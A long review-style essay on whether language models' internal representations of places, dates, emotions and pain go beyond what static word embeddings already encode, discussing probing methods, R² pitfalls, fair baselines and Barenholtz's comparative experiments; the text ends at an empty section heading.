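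A format is not new if static vectors have it too. Static vectors also arrange the months in a circle, so that circle doesn't set language models apart. It would also count against novelty if a fixed matrix could convert the static vectors of new names into their activations. A linear probe could then read from the static vectors anything it could read from the activations.

### Dependence on context

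The activation for "Paris" could encode a latitude near 49 in a story about the Seine, and one near 34 in a story about a drive from Dallas to Paris, Texas. The static vector for "Paris" is the same in both. But the average of the static vectors for all the words in the second story would also shift towards Texas, because "Dallas" is one of them. A fair test has to compare the activation with that average.

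Word order makes a stricter test. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the right of the cup" describe opposite arrangements, but the averages of their word embeddings are identical because they contain the same words. The vector must also stay the same when only the wording changes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) requires a method that measures a model's beliefs to give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Activations that did no better than the average, or that followed the wording when it conflicted with the facts, would count against novelty in this sense.

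### New role

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron's value at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues treat this neuron as a causal world model because changing it changes one aspect of the output as predicted. The result would have counted against a new role if changing the neuron had affected the text no more than a random change of the same size.

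*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) distinguishes this causal method from diagnostic probing, which only decodes a property, and from behavioural probing, which only examines outputs. Correct outputs alone don't show that a model uses an internal structure, because a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table. Li and colleagues add that a transformer may read and write the same information at several layers, so an intervention at a single layer can fail even if the model uses the property. A model can also use a structure only part of the time. The Othello network, for example, represents the board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

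Using a structure in a new role doesn't make the structure new. If someone fed GloVe vectors for city names into a small network that predicts each city's weather, the network might use the rough map of city locations already in the vectors without building its own.

### New generalization

Barenholtz calls for tests that hold out whole groups, and for tests with items whose location or date differs from what their names and neighbours suggest. French Guiana, for example, is on the north coast of South America, but it is part of France and uses the euro. A system that relied only on associations might place it too close to Europe, while a system with an accurate map would not. Regression on static word vectors made an error of this kind when it moved Nauru towards the Seychelles. If a language model's errors matched those of static vectors, that would be evidence against its representations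 being a new kind of structure.

Success on new items is weaker evidence. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) decoded coordinates from a model that had learned local relations between places, and concluded that the model "internalizes a coherent global spatial structure". The probe was a small neural network trained on a random 90 percent of the places and tested on the rest, so most test places probably had neighbours in the training set. Word embeddings can also combine local associations into a global shape, so the experiment needs a baseline of static word embeddings trained on the same descriptions.

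*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests how a model generalizes when it adapts to new tasks. The researcher proposes a set of states, such as latitudes, and creates small datasets in which the correct answer depends only on the state. For example, a dataset could label a few cities 1 if they lie north of the 45th parallel and 0 otherwise. A model that relies on latitude should label new cities by latitude, while one that relies on language or culture should label them differently.

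A model might pass such tests in one domain and fail in another. Li and colleagues call a world model that works only for some situations "local" and speculate that this is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system.

### How a high R² can hide the missing map

Suppose that two towns in one country have latitudes of 40 and 42, and two in another have latitudes of 60 and 62. The mean is 51, and the squared distances from it add up to 121 + 81 + 81 + 121 = 404. A probe that detects only the country predicts 41 for both towns in the first and 61 for both in the second. Each prediction is off by one degree, so

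$$R^2=1-\frac{1+1+1+1}{404}\approx0.99$$

although the probe can't tell which town in either country is further north. Other predictions for the same towns show how little R² depends on that order:

| Predicted latitudes | R² | Order within each country |
|---|---|---|
| 41, 41, 61, 61 | 0.99 | None |
| 42, 40, 62, 60 | 0.96 | Reversed |
| 44, 46, 56, 58 | 0.84 | Correct |

The predictions with the lowest R² are the only ones that put all four towns in the right order from south to north. Their R² is low because they place the two countries too close together, and differences between the countries account for 400 of the 404 units of squared distance. Barenholtz finds that most of the variation among real places is also between countries, and most of the variation among historical figures is between centuries.

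To measure order within countries, one can subtract each country's average from both the predicted and the true latitudes and correlate what remains. The correct order scores 1 and the reversed order −1, and Barenholtz scores predictions that are the same for a whole country as 0. A high score would show that the representation contains more than country markers, but it wouldn't rule out word associations. The names of towns in northern Italy occur near the word "Alps" more often than the names of Sicilian towns do, so a static word vector could also contain some of this order.

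### What a fair comparison has to control

A comparison between a language model and a static baseline should test both on the same items, split the same way into training and test sets. Otherwise, the baseline might be scored only on famous places, because its vocabulary lacks obscure names. The comparison should also use the same kind of probe for both, with the penalty on large weights tuned separately for each.

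*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) argues instead that a fair comparison gives each representation the probe best suited to it. That makes sense for finding the best combination of representation and probe for a task. For the dispute about kinds, using both approaches is more informative. If static vectors catch up with a more flexible probe, the language model's advantage lies more in how its representations encode information than in what information they contain.

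Activations have far more dimensions than static vectors, so Barenholtz reduces them to their 300 strongest components, which he computes from the training items only. Li and colleagues mention another option, a random function that expands the input to the size of the activations, much like Hewitt and Liang's untrained network. If a probe does as well on the expanded input as on the activations, the trained network has contributed little to the probe's success.

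Training text is harder to match. Llama-2 was trained on more than 300 times as much text as the commonly used GloVe vectors, so the text alone could explain a difference in scores. Barenholtz acknowledges that his comparisons can't separate the effects of text, training objective, architecture, context and dimension. Researchers could remove the difference in text by training static vectors on The Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models, and comparing them with those models.

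The choice of layer can also favour the language model, which may have dozens of layers, while a static embedding has one set of vectors. Choosing the layer with the best test score gives the language model many attempts at the test, so researchers should choose the layer using only training data.

None of these controls helps if the wording of the items always agrees with the property. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model considers a sentence true. On a set of common facts, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate. But the training sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, even when they trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes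 had detected something that coincided with truth in the original sentences, which could only be discovered by testing them on sentences in which the two differed.

### What improvement with size can show

Language models get better at geography as they grow, and both sides can cite this as support. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, measured the improvement across about a dozen model families, from very small models to Llama-2. They took place names from Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide dataset, put each one in the question "Where is X in the world?" and trained a linear probe on the activation at the last token of the name.

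Even tiny models yielded a recognizable map, and R² rose consistently with size within each model family. Size was not the only influence, since the largest BERT model, with 336 million parameters, did as well as a Pythia model three times as large. The multilingual XLM-R did worse than comparable models despite being trained on more varied text.

Godey and colleagues tried to rule out that larger models score better only because their vectors are longer. They joined each vector to a copy of itself, and the scores fell slightly. But a copy gives the probe no new numbers to combine, so the experiment can't show what additional, different dimensions would do. They also had no static baseline, so we can't tell from the rise in R² whether larger models go beyond word associations.

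The study contains some evidence about the source of the maps. In the Pythia models, errors tended to be smaller for places whose country was named more often in a sample of the training text. The correlation was mild, and it was not significant for the smallest model. It fits the continuity view, but any system that learns from text should do better on countries that appear in the text more often.

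The accuracy of larger models was also more uneven, although their average error fell on every continent. This can happen if the lowest errors shrink by the largest proportion. For example, if the squared error falls from 100 to 20 in one region and from 200 to 80 in another, the second region's error goes from twice as large as the first's to four times as large.

Smooth improvement shows that a model doesn't have to reach a threshold size to contain decodable geography. It doesn't show that large and small models produce their maps in the same way. In the example of the four towns, replacing a model's country markers with exact coordinates would be a change in kind, but it would raise R² only from 0.99 to 1. Learning better markers could raise R² from 0.5 to 0.99 without changing the kind of structure.

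A sudden jump can be equally misleading. Suppose a model has to write a location as six digits, and an answer counts only if every digit is right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises from 50 to 70 to 90 percent across three model sizes, and errors are independent, the share of correct answers rises from 2 to 12 to 53 percent. The largest model would seem to have suddenly learned geography, although accuracy on single digits rose steadily.

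More recent work has not settled the question. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Patel and Pavlick as showing that large models are good at grounding, which here means connecting concepts learned from text with the real world after a few examples. But large models' advantage on such a task can reflect the same smooth improvement that probes find. The largest model Barenholtz tested was Llama-2-7B. He says that larger models may contain more than coarse sorting, and that researchers should compare them with the baseline.

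### What philosophers require of a representation

In machine learning, "representation" often means any activation. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a more specific assumption behind much probing. In its strong form, the assumption is that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property. By that standard, GloVe represents latitude, at least roughly.

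Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. A probe can test whether activations carry the information. To test for use, a researcher reduces the information about the property, leaves information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether performance gets worse.

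The test for misrepresentation works in the opposite direction. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has encoded "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that it encodes a noun and leaves everything else unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the suspicion was right.

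Such precise changes are difficult in practice. Harding points out that the repeated deletions in amnesic probing can also remove information about other properties, and that the targeted information may survive in a form linear probes can't detect. She therefore treats representation as a matter of degree, and her criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that her criteria apply only relative to a task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. The objection matters for world models. If a model used latitude only to answer questions about climate, it would represent latitude for that task, but one would hesitate to say that it had a map.

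Belief is a more demanding case. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation of truth:

- Accuracy means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer.
- Coherence means that they stay consistent when someone rewords, negates or combines sentences.
- Uniformity means that the same readout works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
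- Use means that the model relies on them in deciding what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief representations (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) all come in degrees. Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, because a separate readout for every subject would not show what a model believes about a new one. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention weak evidence against uniformity, a finding that the direction for truth seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

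The table shows how these standards relate to the five ways in which a structure can be new.

| Standard | Information | Format | Context | Role | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong probing assumption | Decodable | Any the probe can read | Not required | Not required | New items |
| Harding | Decodable | Any the system can use | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Accurate | Same readout for all subjects | Consistent across wordings | Required | Across subjects |
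| Li and colleagues, learned and causal world model | Not readable from the input in an equally simple way | Simple readout | Not required | Required | May be local |

Only Li and colleagues compare the structure with what was already in the data. A language model could meet Harding's criteria, or even Herrmann and Levinstein's, with a structure derived from co-occurrence statistics. It would then represent latitude or truth in a sense that no table of word vectors does, because the table has no task to perform. The structure would still not be new.

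## Places and dates when both are tested on the same items

The most direct way to compare language models with word embeddings is to run the same probe on the same names. Gurnee and Tegmark did not test static embeddings on their datasets, and the older studies of word vectors used different places, so nobody could tell how much of the difference in scores came from the choice of names. Barenholtz added this comparison when he revised his paper in October 2026.

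The March version covered only 100 cities and 194 historical figures and included no language model. Its probes recovered latitude with an R² of 0.71 and average yearly temperature with an R² of 0.47. Barenholtz could only note that Llama-2 had scored higher on other, larger sets of names. He also chose names that were in the embeddings' vocabularies, which may have favoured easy cases.

The revision uses Gurnee and Tegmark's worldwide places and historical figures, with the same split into training and test items. It adds two language models, Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, and static vectors for identified people and places. In March, Barenholtz wrote that word embeddings yield "fairly fine-grained geographic structure", but by October he had concluded that neither word embeddings nor language models order places well within a country.

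### Averaged names

Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and trained a ridge regression on these averages. The table gives R² on about 7,000 held-out names in each dataset.

| Vectors | Coordinates | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| word2vec, Google News | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.78 |

Static vectors recover roughly half of the variance, although they ignore word order. Between 8 and 15 percent of the place names contain no word in the vectors' vocabulary, and Barenholtz scored each set of vectors only on the names it covers. Llama-2-7B closes about 70 percent of the gap between fastText and a perfect score on coordinates, and about half of the gap on year of death. The word2vec vectors were trained on far more text than the GloVe vectors but score lower on dates, perhaps because that text came from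 newspapers, which seldom mention people who died in the Middle Ages.

The scores for Llama-2 are well established. Barenholtz's own runs came within about 0.01 of the published values, and Garg separately repeated the probe on New York places with the 7B model and got 0.218, compared with Gurnee and Tegmark's 0.219. The static embedding scores are newer, and nobody appears to have repeated them independently. Gurnee and Tegmark do not appear to have replied.

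Language models' scores rise through the early layers, partly because the tokenizer splits up names. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97 percent of the names into more than one token, usually about three, so the last token's vector represents only the final fragment of the name until attention adds information from the others. Gurnee and Tegmark's results don't show this starting point because they began probing at layer 1. To account for the split names, Barenholtz averaged the layer-0 vectors of all the tokens in a name, creating a static baseline from the language model's own input table. This average still scored below the later layers, so most of the improvement comes from the layers' processing.

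### Vectors for identified people and places

Averaged word vectors do not distinguish places that share a name, so Barenholtz also tested entity vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, which other researchers had trained on the English Wikipedia of April 2018. Each article has its own vector of 300 numbers. Training adjusts the vector to predict which other articles the article links to and which words appear around links to it.

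Entity vectors exist for 89 percent of the places and 63 percent of the people. The table of R² values shows that the items with entity vectors are easier for every kind of vector, so the entity vectors' scores aren't comparable with scores on the full datasets.

| Vectors | Latitude / longitude, items with an entity vector | Latitude / longitude, other items | Year of death, items with an entity vector | Year of death, other items |
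|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

On the easier items, entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and nearly match Llama-2-7B on year of death. Llama-2-7B is still clearly better on coordinates, and the gap looks larger in median error than in R². Its median error is 758 km, compared with 2,448 km for the entity vectors.

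Barenholtz calls the entity vectors an existence proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding once it is settled which person or place a name refers to. Comparing them with a language model is unfair because Wikipedia2Vec is given the identity of each item, while Llama-2 has to infer it from a string such as "Blanche of Castile". The place names in the test also come from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's article on a given year lists people who died that year and links to their articles, so a vector that predicts linked articles may encode the date almost directly.

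The comparison nevertheless weakens the case for a new kind of structure, because it suggests that much of the language models' lead comes from identifying who or what a name refers to. This is a computation that a table of word vectors can't do. But the facts a language model retrieves after identifying the place may be much the same as those in the entity vector.

### The right country and the wrong town

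A probe can reach a high R² by identifying only the country each place is in. To measure how high R² can get this way on the real data, Barenholtz built an oracle that receives each place's true country and predicts the average position of the training places there. For people, the oracle receives the century of death. Its R² is between 0.96 and 1.00, higher than any model's. A language model could therefore raise R² from GloVe's 0.5 to nearly 1 just by sorting places into countries more reliably.

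The ordinary probe does much worse within countries. With country averages removed, the correlations between predicted and true values for latitude and longitude were 0.35 and 0.23 with Llama-2-7B, 0.20 and 0.12 with Pythia-2.8B, and 0.06 and 0.05 with GloVe. He concludes that the language models' advantage lies mostly in coarse sorting. Richer word associations should improve this kind of sorting, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions.

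The argument has a weakness for dates, because centuries are just ranges of the number that the probe has to predict, whereas a country is a real unit that affects how people write. Death years spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of about 29 years, and the standard deviation across the whole dataset is roughly 450 years. Differences within centuries must then account for about 29²/450², or 0.4 percent, of the variance. Differences between centuries account for the other 99.6 percent, which is the figure Barenholtz measured. That figure would be the same whatever words people used about the past.

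A low correlation within centuries also fails to distinguish century labels from a blurred timeline. Suppose that the activations encode a true timeline and that the probe's errors are random and equally large everywhere. If $w$ is the share of the variance within groups, the correlation within groups should be about

$$r\approx\sqrt{\frac{R^2\,w}{R^2\,w+1-R^2}}$$

With $w=0.004$, this gives 0.12 for Llama-2-7B, 0.10 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.06 for GloVe. The measured values are 0.12, 0.10 and 0.05. An evenly blurred timeline therefore explains the date results as well as century labels do, for both word embeddings and language models.

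For places, the same calculation supports Barenholtz. If about 4 percent of the variance in latitude lies within countries, an evenly blurred map would give correlations of 0.48 for Llama-2-7B and 0.19 for GloVe. The measured correlations, 0.35 and 0.06, are clearly lower, so the ordinary probe is better at finding the country than at ordering the towns inside it.

Language models' answers have a similar pattern. In *GPSBench* (2026), a set of tests about GPS coordinates, every model identified the right city less than a quarter of the time, but 80 percent of the answers with a wrong city had the right country. Another task gave a city's name and one of its coordinates and asked for the other to within 0.1 degrees, which is about 11 km for latitude. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, succeeded 12 percent of the time. *GPSBench* takes the models' stable performance when coordinates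 were shifted by up to 1 km as a sign of generalized geographic knowledge, but shifts that small would leave most points in the same city. Newer models may do better, and a written answer can be less precise than the activations behind it.

### Order that the ordinary probe misses

In his most informative experiments, Barenholtz removed information from the activations and trained a new probe on what remained. For places, he removed the country by fitting a regression that predicts each activation from the country alone, then subtracting the prediction. This is close to subtracting the average activation of all the places in the country. For people, he did the same with the century of death.

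He then removed what the activations share with the averaged word vectors. To do this, he removed country from the word vectors too, fitted a linear map from the residual word vectors to the residual activations, and subtracted the map's predictions from the latter. As a control, he removed random directions that accounted for the same amount of variance. The table gives the correlations for latitude and longitude within countries, and for year of death within centuries.

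| What the new probe receives | Pythia-2.8B, places | Llama-2-7B, places | Pythia-2.8B, people | Llama-2-7B, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Country or century removed | 0.47 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Random directions removed as well | 0.46 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Static structure removed instead | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

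A probe trained with the country averages removed can barely predict where a place lies on the globe (R² is 0.01 or less), but it orders places within a country much better than an ordinary probe does. An ordinary probe minimizes the total squared error, and nearly all of that error comes from differences between countries. Training therefore favours weights that separate Italy from Norway, even if they put the Italian towns in the wrong order. Without the country averages, those weights no longer reduce the error, so the new probe can fit the differences between towns.

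The tiny R² is consistent with this explanation. A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30 percent of the variance within countries, and 30 percent of 4 percent is about 0.01.

The activations therefore contain finer structure that the ordinary probe misses. This structure is still far from an accurate map, since about 70 percent of the variation in latitude within countries remains unexplained. But it does not fit the statement in Barenholtz's abstract that every representation orders items poorly within groups. For places in language models, the poor ordering is due more to the ordinary probe than to the activations.

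Barenholtz did not give static vectors the same test, so it is unclear whether the finer structure is peculiar to language models. GloVe's 0.06 and 0.05 come from the ordinary probe and are not comparable to Llama-2-7B's 0.55 and 0.53. GloVe might also improve once the country averages are removed. There is indirect evidence that the word vectors contain some order within countries. Removing their structure from Llama-2-7B's activations lowers the correlations by 0.07 and 0.12 more than removing random directions does, and the 95 percent intervals for both differences exclude zero.

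Most of the order remains after this removal, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.39. Word associations could still explain what remains, because the subtraction removes only what a linear map can predict from averaged names. It leaves the associations of a particular town, which would be in an entity vector but not in an average of common words. Names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" also give the model the state directly. A better test would subtract the entity vectors from the activations and also train a new probe on the entity vectors after removing the country.

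The results for dates are different. Removing the century does not improve the order of death years, and removing the static structure eliminates nearly all of the little order there was. Almost everything language models encode about the order of deaths within a century is therefore also in averaged word vectors.

Barenholtz also tried the reverse, joining the static vectors end to end with the full activations, which raised no score by more than 0.01. So the activations already contain all the information about places and dates that a linear probe can get from the averaged word vectors. The dispute is only about what else the activations contain.

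Single neurons also provide evidence of structure within countries. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, gave Mistral-7B the names of 9,959 places in Italy, 6,294 in the United Kingdom and 4,090 in four American states. They compared each neuron's values at neighbouring places using Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 if the values are scattered at random and near 1 if neighbours have almost the same value. In the three layers they examined, 1,841 neurons, or 15 percent, had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3. The values of several of these neurons changed gradually from the north of Italy to the south.

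They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of features from a large learned set. Only 67 of its 32,768 features had a clear spatial pattern, but one of these was active for places across southern Italy and hardly anywhere else. The prompts did not mention northern or southern Italy.

De Sabbata and colleagues' prompts gave the province after each town's name, and they averaged the activations over the whole prompt. A neuron that responds similarly to the province names "Palermo" and "Catania" would therefore produce the gradient they found, even without any information about individual towns. Static vectors for the provinces might produce it too, since the names of southern provinces probably appear in similar contexts. The study had no static baseline, so it confirms some structure within countries but not that this structure is new.

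### The words behind the map

If static vectors encode location through word associations, removing the directions tied to the relevant words should make location harder to predict. Barenholtz tested this on GloVe with six categories of words. For country names, he took the vectors of 68 names and found up to 20 directions in which they differ most. He removed those directions from every place's vector and trained a new probe. For comparison, he did the same with 200 sets of random words, matched in number, frequency, capitalization and vector length. The table gives the average drop in R² for these random sets in brackets. Before any removal, R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude.

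| Category removed | Loss of R², latitude | Loss of R², longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Cardinal directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economy | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

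Country names matter most, which fits the finding that the probe mainly sorts places into countries. Removing climate words affects predictions of latitude but not longitude, as expected, since temperature changes much more from north to south. But removing any one category loses only a small part of the signal.

The March version had reported larger effects. In its 100 cities, removing all six categories at once took out 105 of the 300 dimensions and cut R² for latitude from 0.71 to 0.27, while removing 105 random dimensions lowered it by only 0.05. For temperature, R² fell from 0.47 to −0.83. Words such as "dengue" and "tropical" marked the hot end of the scale, and "chemist" and "skiing" the cold end. These results suggested that a recognizable vocabulary carries much of the geographic information. The larger dataset suggests that the information is spread thinly over many words, but the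 revision removes the categories one at a time and so does not repeat the test of removing all six together.

The small sample may also explain why the March probes failed on cities' elevation, population and income per person. Gupta and colleagues had some success predicting the last two for whole countries. Barenholtz himself warned that a failed linear probe on so few items does not show that the vectors lack the information.

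### Places outside the training data

A random split into training and test items always trains the probe on neighbours of the test places. To make the test harder, Barenholtz held out one continent at a time. He used layer 19 of each language model, a choice he had made in advance. The table gives median errors in degrees of latitude and longitude.

| Continent held out | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
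|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 24.7 / 32.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 19.5 / 16.9 |
| Americas | 19.1 / 141.9 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 26.6 / 152.5 |
| Asia | 12.0 / 76.9 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 6.5 / 70.3 |
| Europe | 37.8 / 38.7 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 34.4 / 23.6 |
| Oceania | 61.2 / 168.2 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 54.4 / 147.8 |
| None (random division) | 12 / 34 | 5 / 13 | 3 / 8 |

R² is negative for every set of vectors over all five continents combined. GloVe scores −0.52 for latitude and −0.89 for longitude, somewhat worse than the language models. The errors of more than 140 degrees for the Americas are weak evidence about the representations, because the probe has to extrapolate so far beyond its training range.

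The probe fails more seriously on Oceania. Sydney is only about 11 degrees further east than Tokyo and about as far south as Cape Town and Buenos Aires, which are all on continents that stayed in the training data. A probe that read global coordinates should therefore have come fairly close. With Llama-2-7B's median errors, a place at Sydney's position would be placed in the Sahara. This may be because the probe relies on language and culture, which Australia shares with Britain and North America, and so averages their positions with others.

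The most successful case is latitude in Asia, where Llama-2-7B's median error of 6.5 degrees is about half GloVe's. Asia's latitudes overlap with those of the other continents, so predicting them requires no extrapolation. Even so, the error is twice as large as with a random split.

For historical figures, every method has smaller errors when the missing period is in the middle of the timeline than when it is at either end. When Barenholtz held out the fourth of his five periods, from 1600 to 1814, Llama-2-7B's median error was 97 years, compared with 101 for all people under a random split. GloVe's was 183, compared with 174. Both kinds of vector can place people roughly in a period that the probe was not trained on, and Llama-2-7B's do so more accurately. But guessing the middle of that period for everyone would give an error of only about 54 years, so the result is no evidence that the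 vectors order people by date within it. For the earliest period, which ends in 1150, the errors rise to 509 years for Llama-2-7B and 644 for GloVe.

A flat map also puts neighbouring Pacific islands at opposite edges, because longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees there. The globe probes of jacob_drori avoid this problem, but the test places were a random fifth of the dataset, with no region held out. The analysis also left out places whose country the model could not name, and a probe that depends on country markers would fail worst on those places. A commenter on the post, gabrielrecc, suspected that associations between the names of nearby places would produce a similar globe in very simple models. Running the same probe on static vectors would test this.

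*More than Correlation* (2023) trained probes of this kind to minimize distance over the Earth's surface instead of errors in degrees, and their predictions for new places were again accurate. It draws the stronger conclusion that the models' activations encode the geometry of the world as well as latitude and longitude. But using a different measure of error does not rule out country markers.

In all these experiments, the held-out places are missing only from the probe's training data. The language model has already read about Australia, so the experiments test whether its activations for Australian places follow the same system as those for other places. Park ran a different test, withholding places from the models' original training as well. These were 100 invented cities scattered around a point in the Atlantic, so the models could not have learned associations for them from earlier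 text. But the cities were abstract points in geometry problems, so the models' difficulties in adding them to an existing map may not carry over to models trained on ordinary text.

Chu and colleagues trained models on Airbnb listings, which are closer to ordinary language, and withheld whole districts of Los Angeles and London. They compared the models with a simple method that copies the descriptions of the four nearest training locations. The table gives the similarity between generated and real descriptions for GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

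| Method | Los Angeles, withheld districts | London, withheld districts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the four nearest listings | 0.521 | 0.531 |
| Arbitrary label for each grid square | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Coordinates as text | 0.533 | 0.552 |
| Continuous numerical code | 0.552 | 0.561 |

The model did slightly better than copying when its input contained usable information about nearness, and worse when it received arbitrary labels. It had therefore learned more than a list of neighbouring descriptions. The differences are small, and the other two models gained even less from the continuous code. The score depends on style as well as accuracy about the location.

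To check for this, Chu and colleagues used the generated descriptions to train a separate system that finds the location of a text. The true location fell within the 1 percent of London that the system rated most likely in 55.1 percent of cases without extra descriptions, 55.5 percent with copied ones and 56.0 percent with those from the best language model. Descriptions generated from coordinates written as text did not consistently help, although they had scored higher than copies on similarity.

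Chu and colleagues also grouped the models' activations by similarity and plotted the groups on a map of Los Angeles. Before training on the listings, the groups were scattered almost at random over the city. After training, the groups were compact and contiguous in models that received the continuous code, but models that received coordinates as text still had many isolated patches. At the scale of city districts, then, the additional training produced the spatial order, which was clearest when the input already placed nearby locations close together.

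## Pain and emotion under the same control

Researchers can check a probe for latitude against a map, but they have no such reference for a language model's inner states. To study pain and emotion, they start from texts about people who feel something and look for directions in the activations that distinguish these texts from others. Two studies from 2026 did this on a large scale and also used steering, which means adding the directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Barenholtz repeated each study's search for directions with static word embeddings.

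### How the two studies found their directions

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. They told the model it "must NEVER use the word" for the emotion or any direct synonym. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over the other emotions' stories. They then removed the directions that account for half the variation in activations among neutral dialogues. These directions probably reflect things like length and formatting.

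*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) summarizes how the 171 vectors are arranged. Their strongest component accounts for about 27 percent of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is). The second accounts for about 14 percent and correlates at 0.66 with arousal (how agitated a person is).

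In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a direction specific to pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 100 sentences about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain, and 100 controls that share one feature with pain, such as fear, anger, bad news or a harmless bodily sensation. Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers read the activation at the colon. They subtracted the mean activation for the controls from the mean for pain to get a direction, then removed from it the directions that account for half the variation among the controls. They also wrote a second set of sentences with a strict template, in which only one or two key words change.

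On held-out sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an AUC of 0.91 to 1.00 for the free sentences and 0.85 to 0.94 for the template. Models with 2 billion parameters did about as well as models with 72 billion, and training as a chat assistant made little difference.

### Pain sentences as averages of words

Barenholtz replaced each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the sentence. The table gives the AUC on held-out sentences. The keyword scores come from an independent review of the pain study and are the best achieved by several classifiers based on surface features such as word counts.

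| Vectors | Free sentences | Template sentences | Pain against intense positive experiences | Pain against everyday statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword baseline | 0.73 | 0.67 | – | – |
| GloVe | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| word2vec | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| fastText | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 25 language models | 0.91–1.00 | 0.85–0.94 | – | – |

Static vectors score about halfway between keywords and the language models, which weakens the review's conclusion, drawn from the keyword scores, that the separation is not lexical. Static vectors do much worse at telling pain from intense positive experiences, perhaps because people describe both with words for strong feeling. Tagliabue and colleagues report that every language model separates the two, but they give no AUC, so it is unclear how much better the models do.

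They also had to show that the direction represents pain and not distress in general. At first, their main evidence was its low cosine similarity with the directions for fear (0.12) and negative emotion (0.21). In a revised version of the paper, they show that these low values come largely from how they built the direction.

Suppose, to simplify, that activations have two components, general distress and something specific to pain, and that the averages are (2, 1) for pain, (2, 0) for fear and (0, 0) for neutral sentences. Measured from neutral, pain and fear have a cosine of 0.89. If fear and neutral sentences serve as the controls, their average is (1, 0), and subtracting it from pain leaves (1, 1). The controls vary only in distress, so the cleaning step removes the distress component, which is all that pain and fear share. The result is (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0 with fear.

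When Tagliabue and colleagues instead measured every direction from neutral sentences, the pain direction's cosine rose to 0.58 with fear and 0.77 with negative emotion. Static vectors give almost the same results. Their cosines rise from between −0.01 and 0.05 to between 0.54 and 0.61 for fear, and from between 0.14 and 0.23 to between 0.71 and 0.76 for negative emotion. However, the pain direction overlaps more with sadness in the language models (0.38) than in the static vectors (0.10 to 0.19).

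### Who is being hurt

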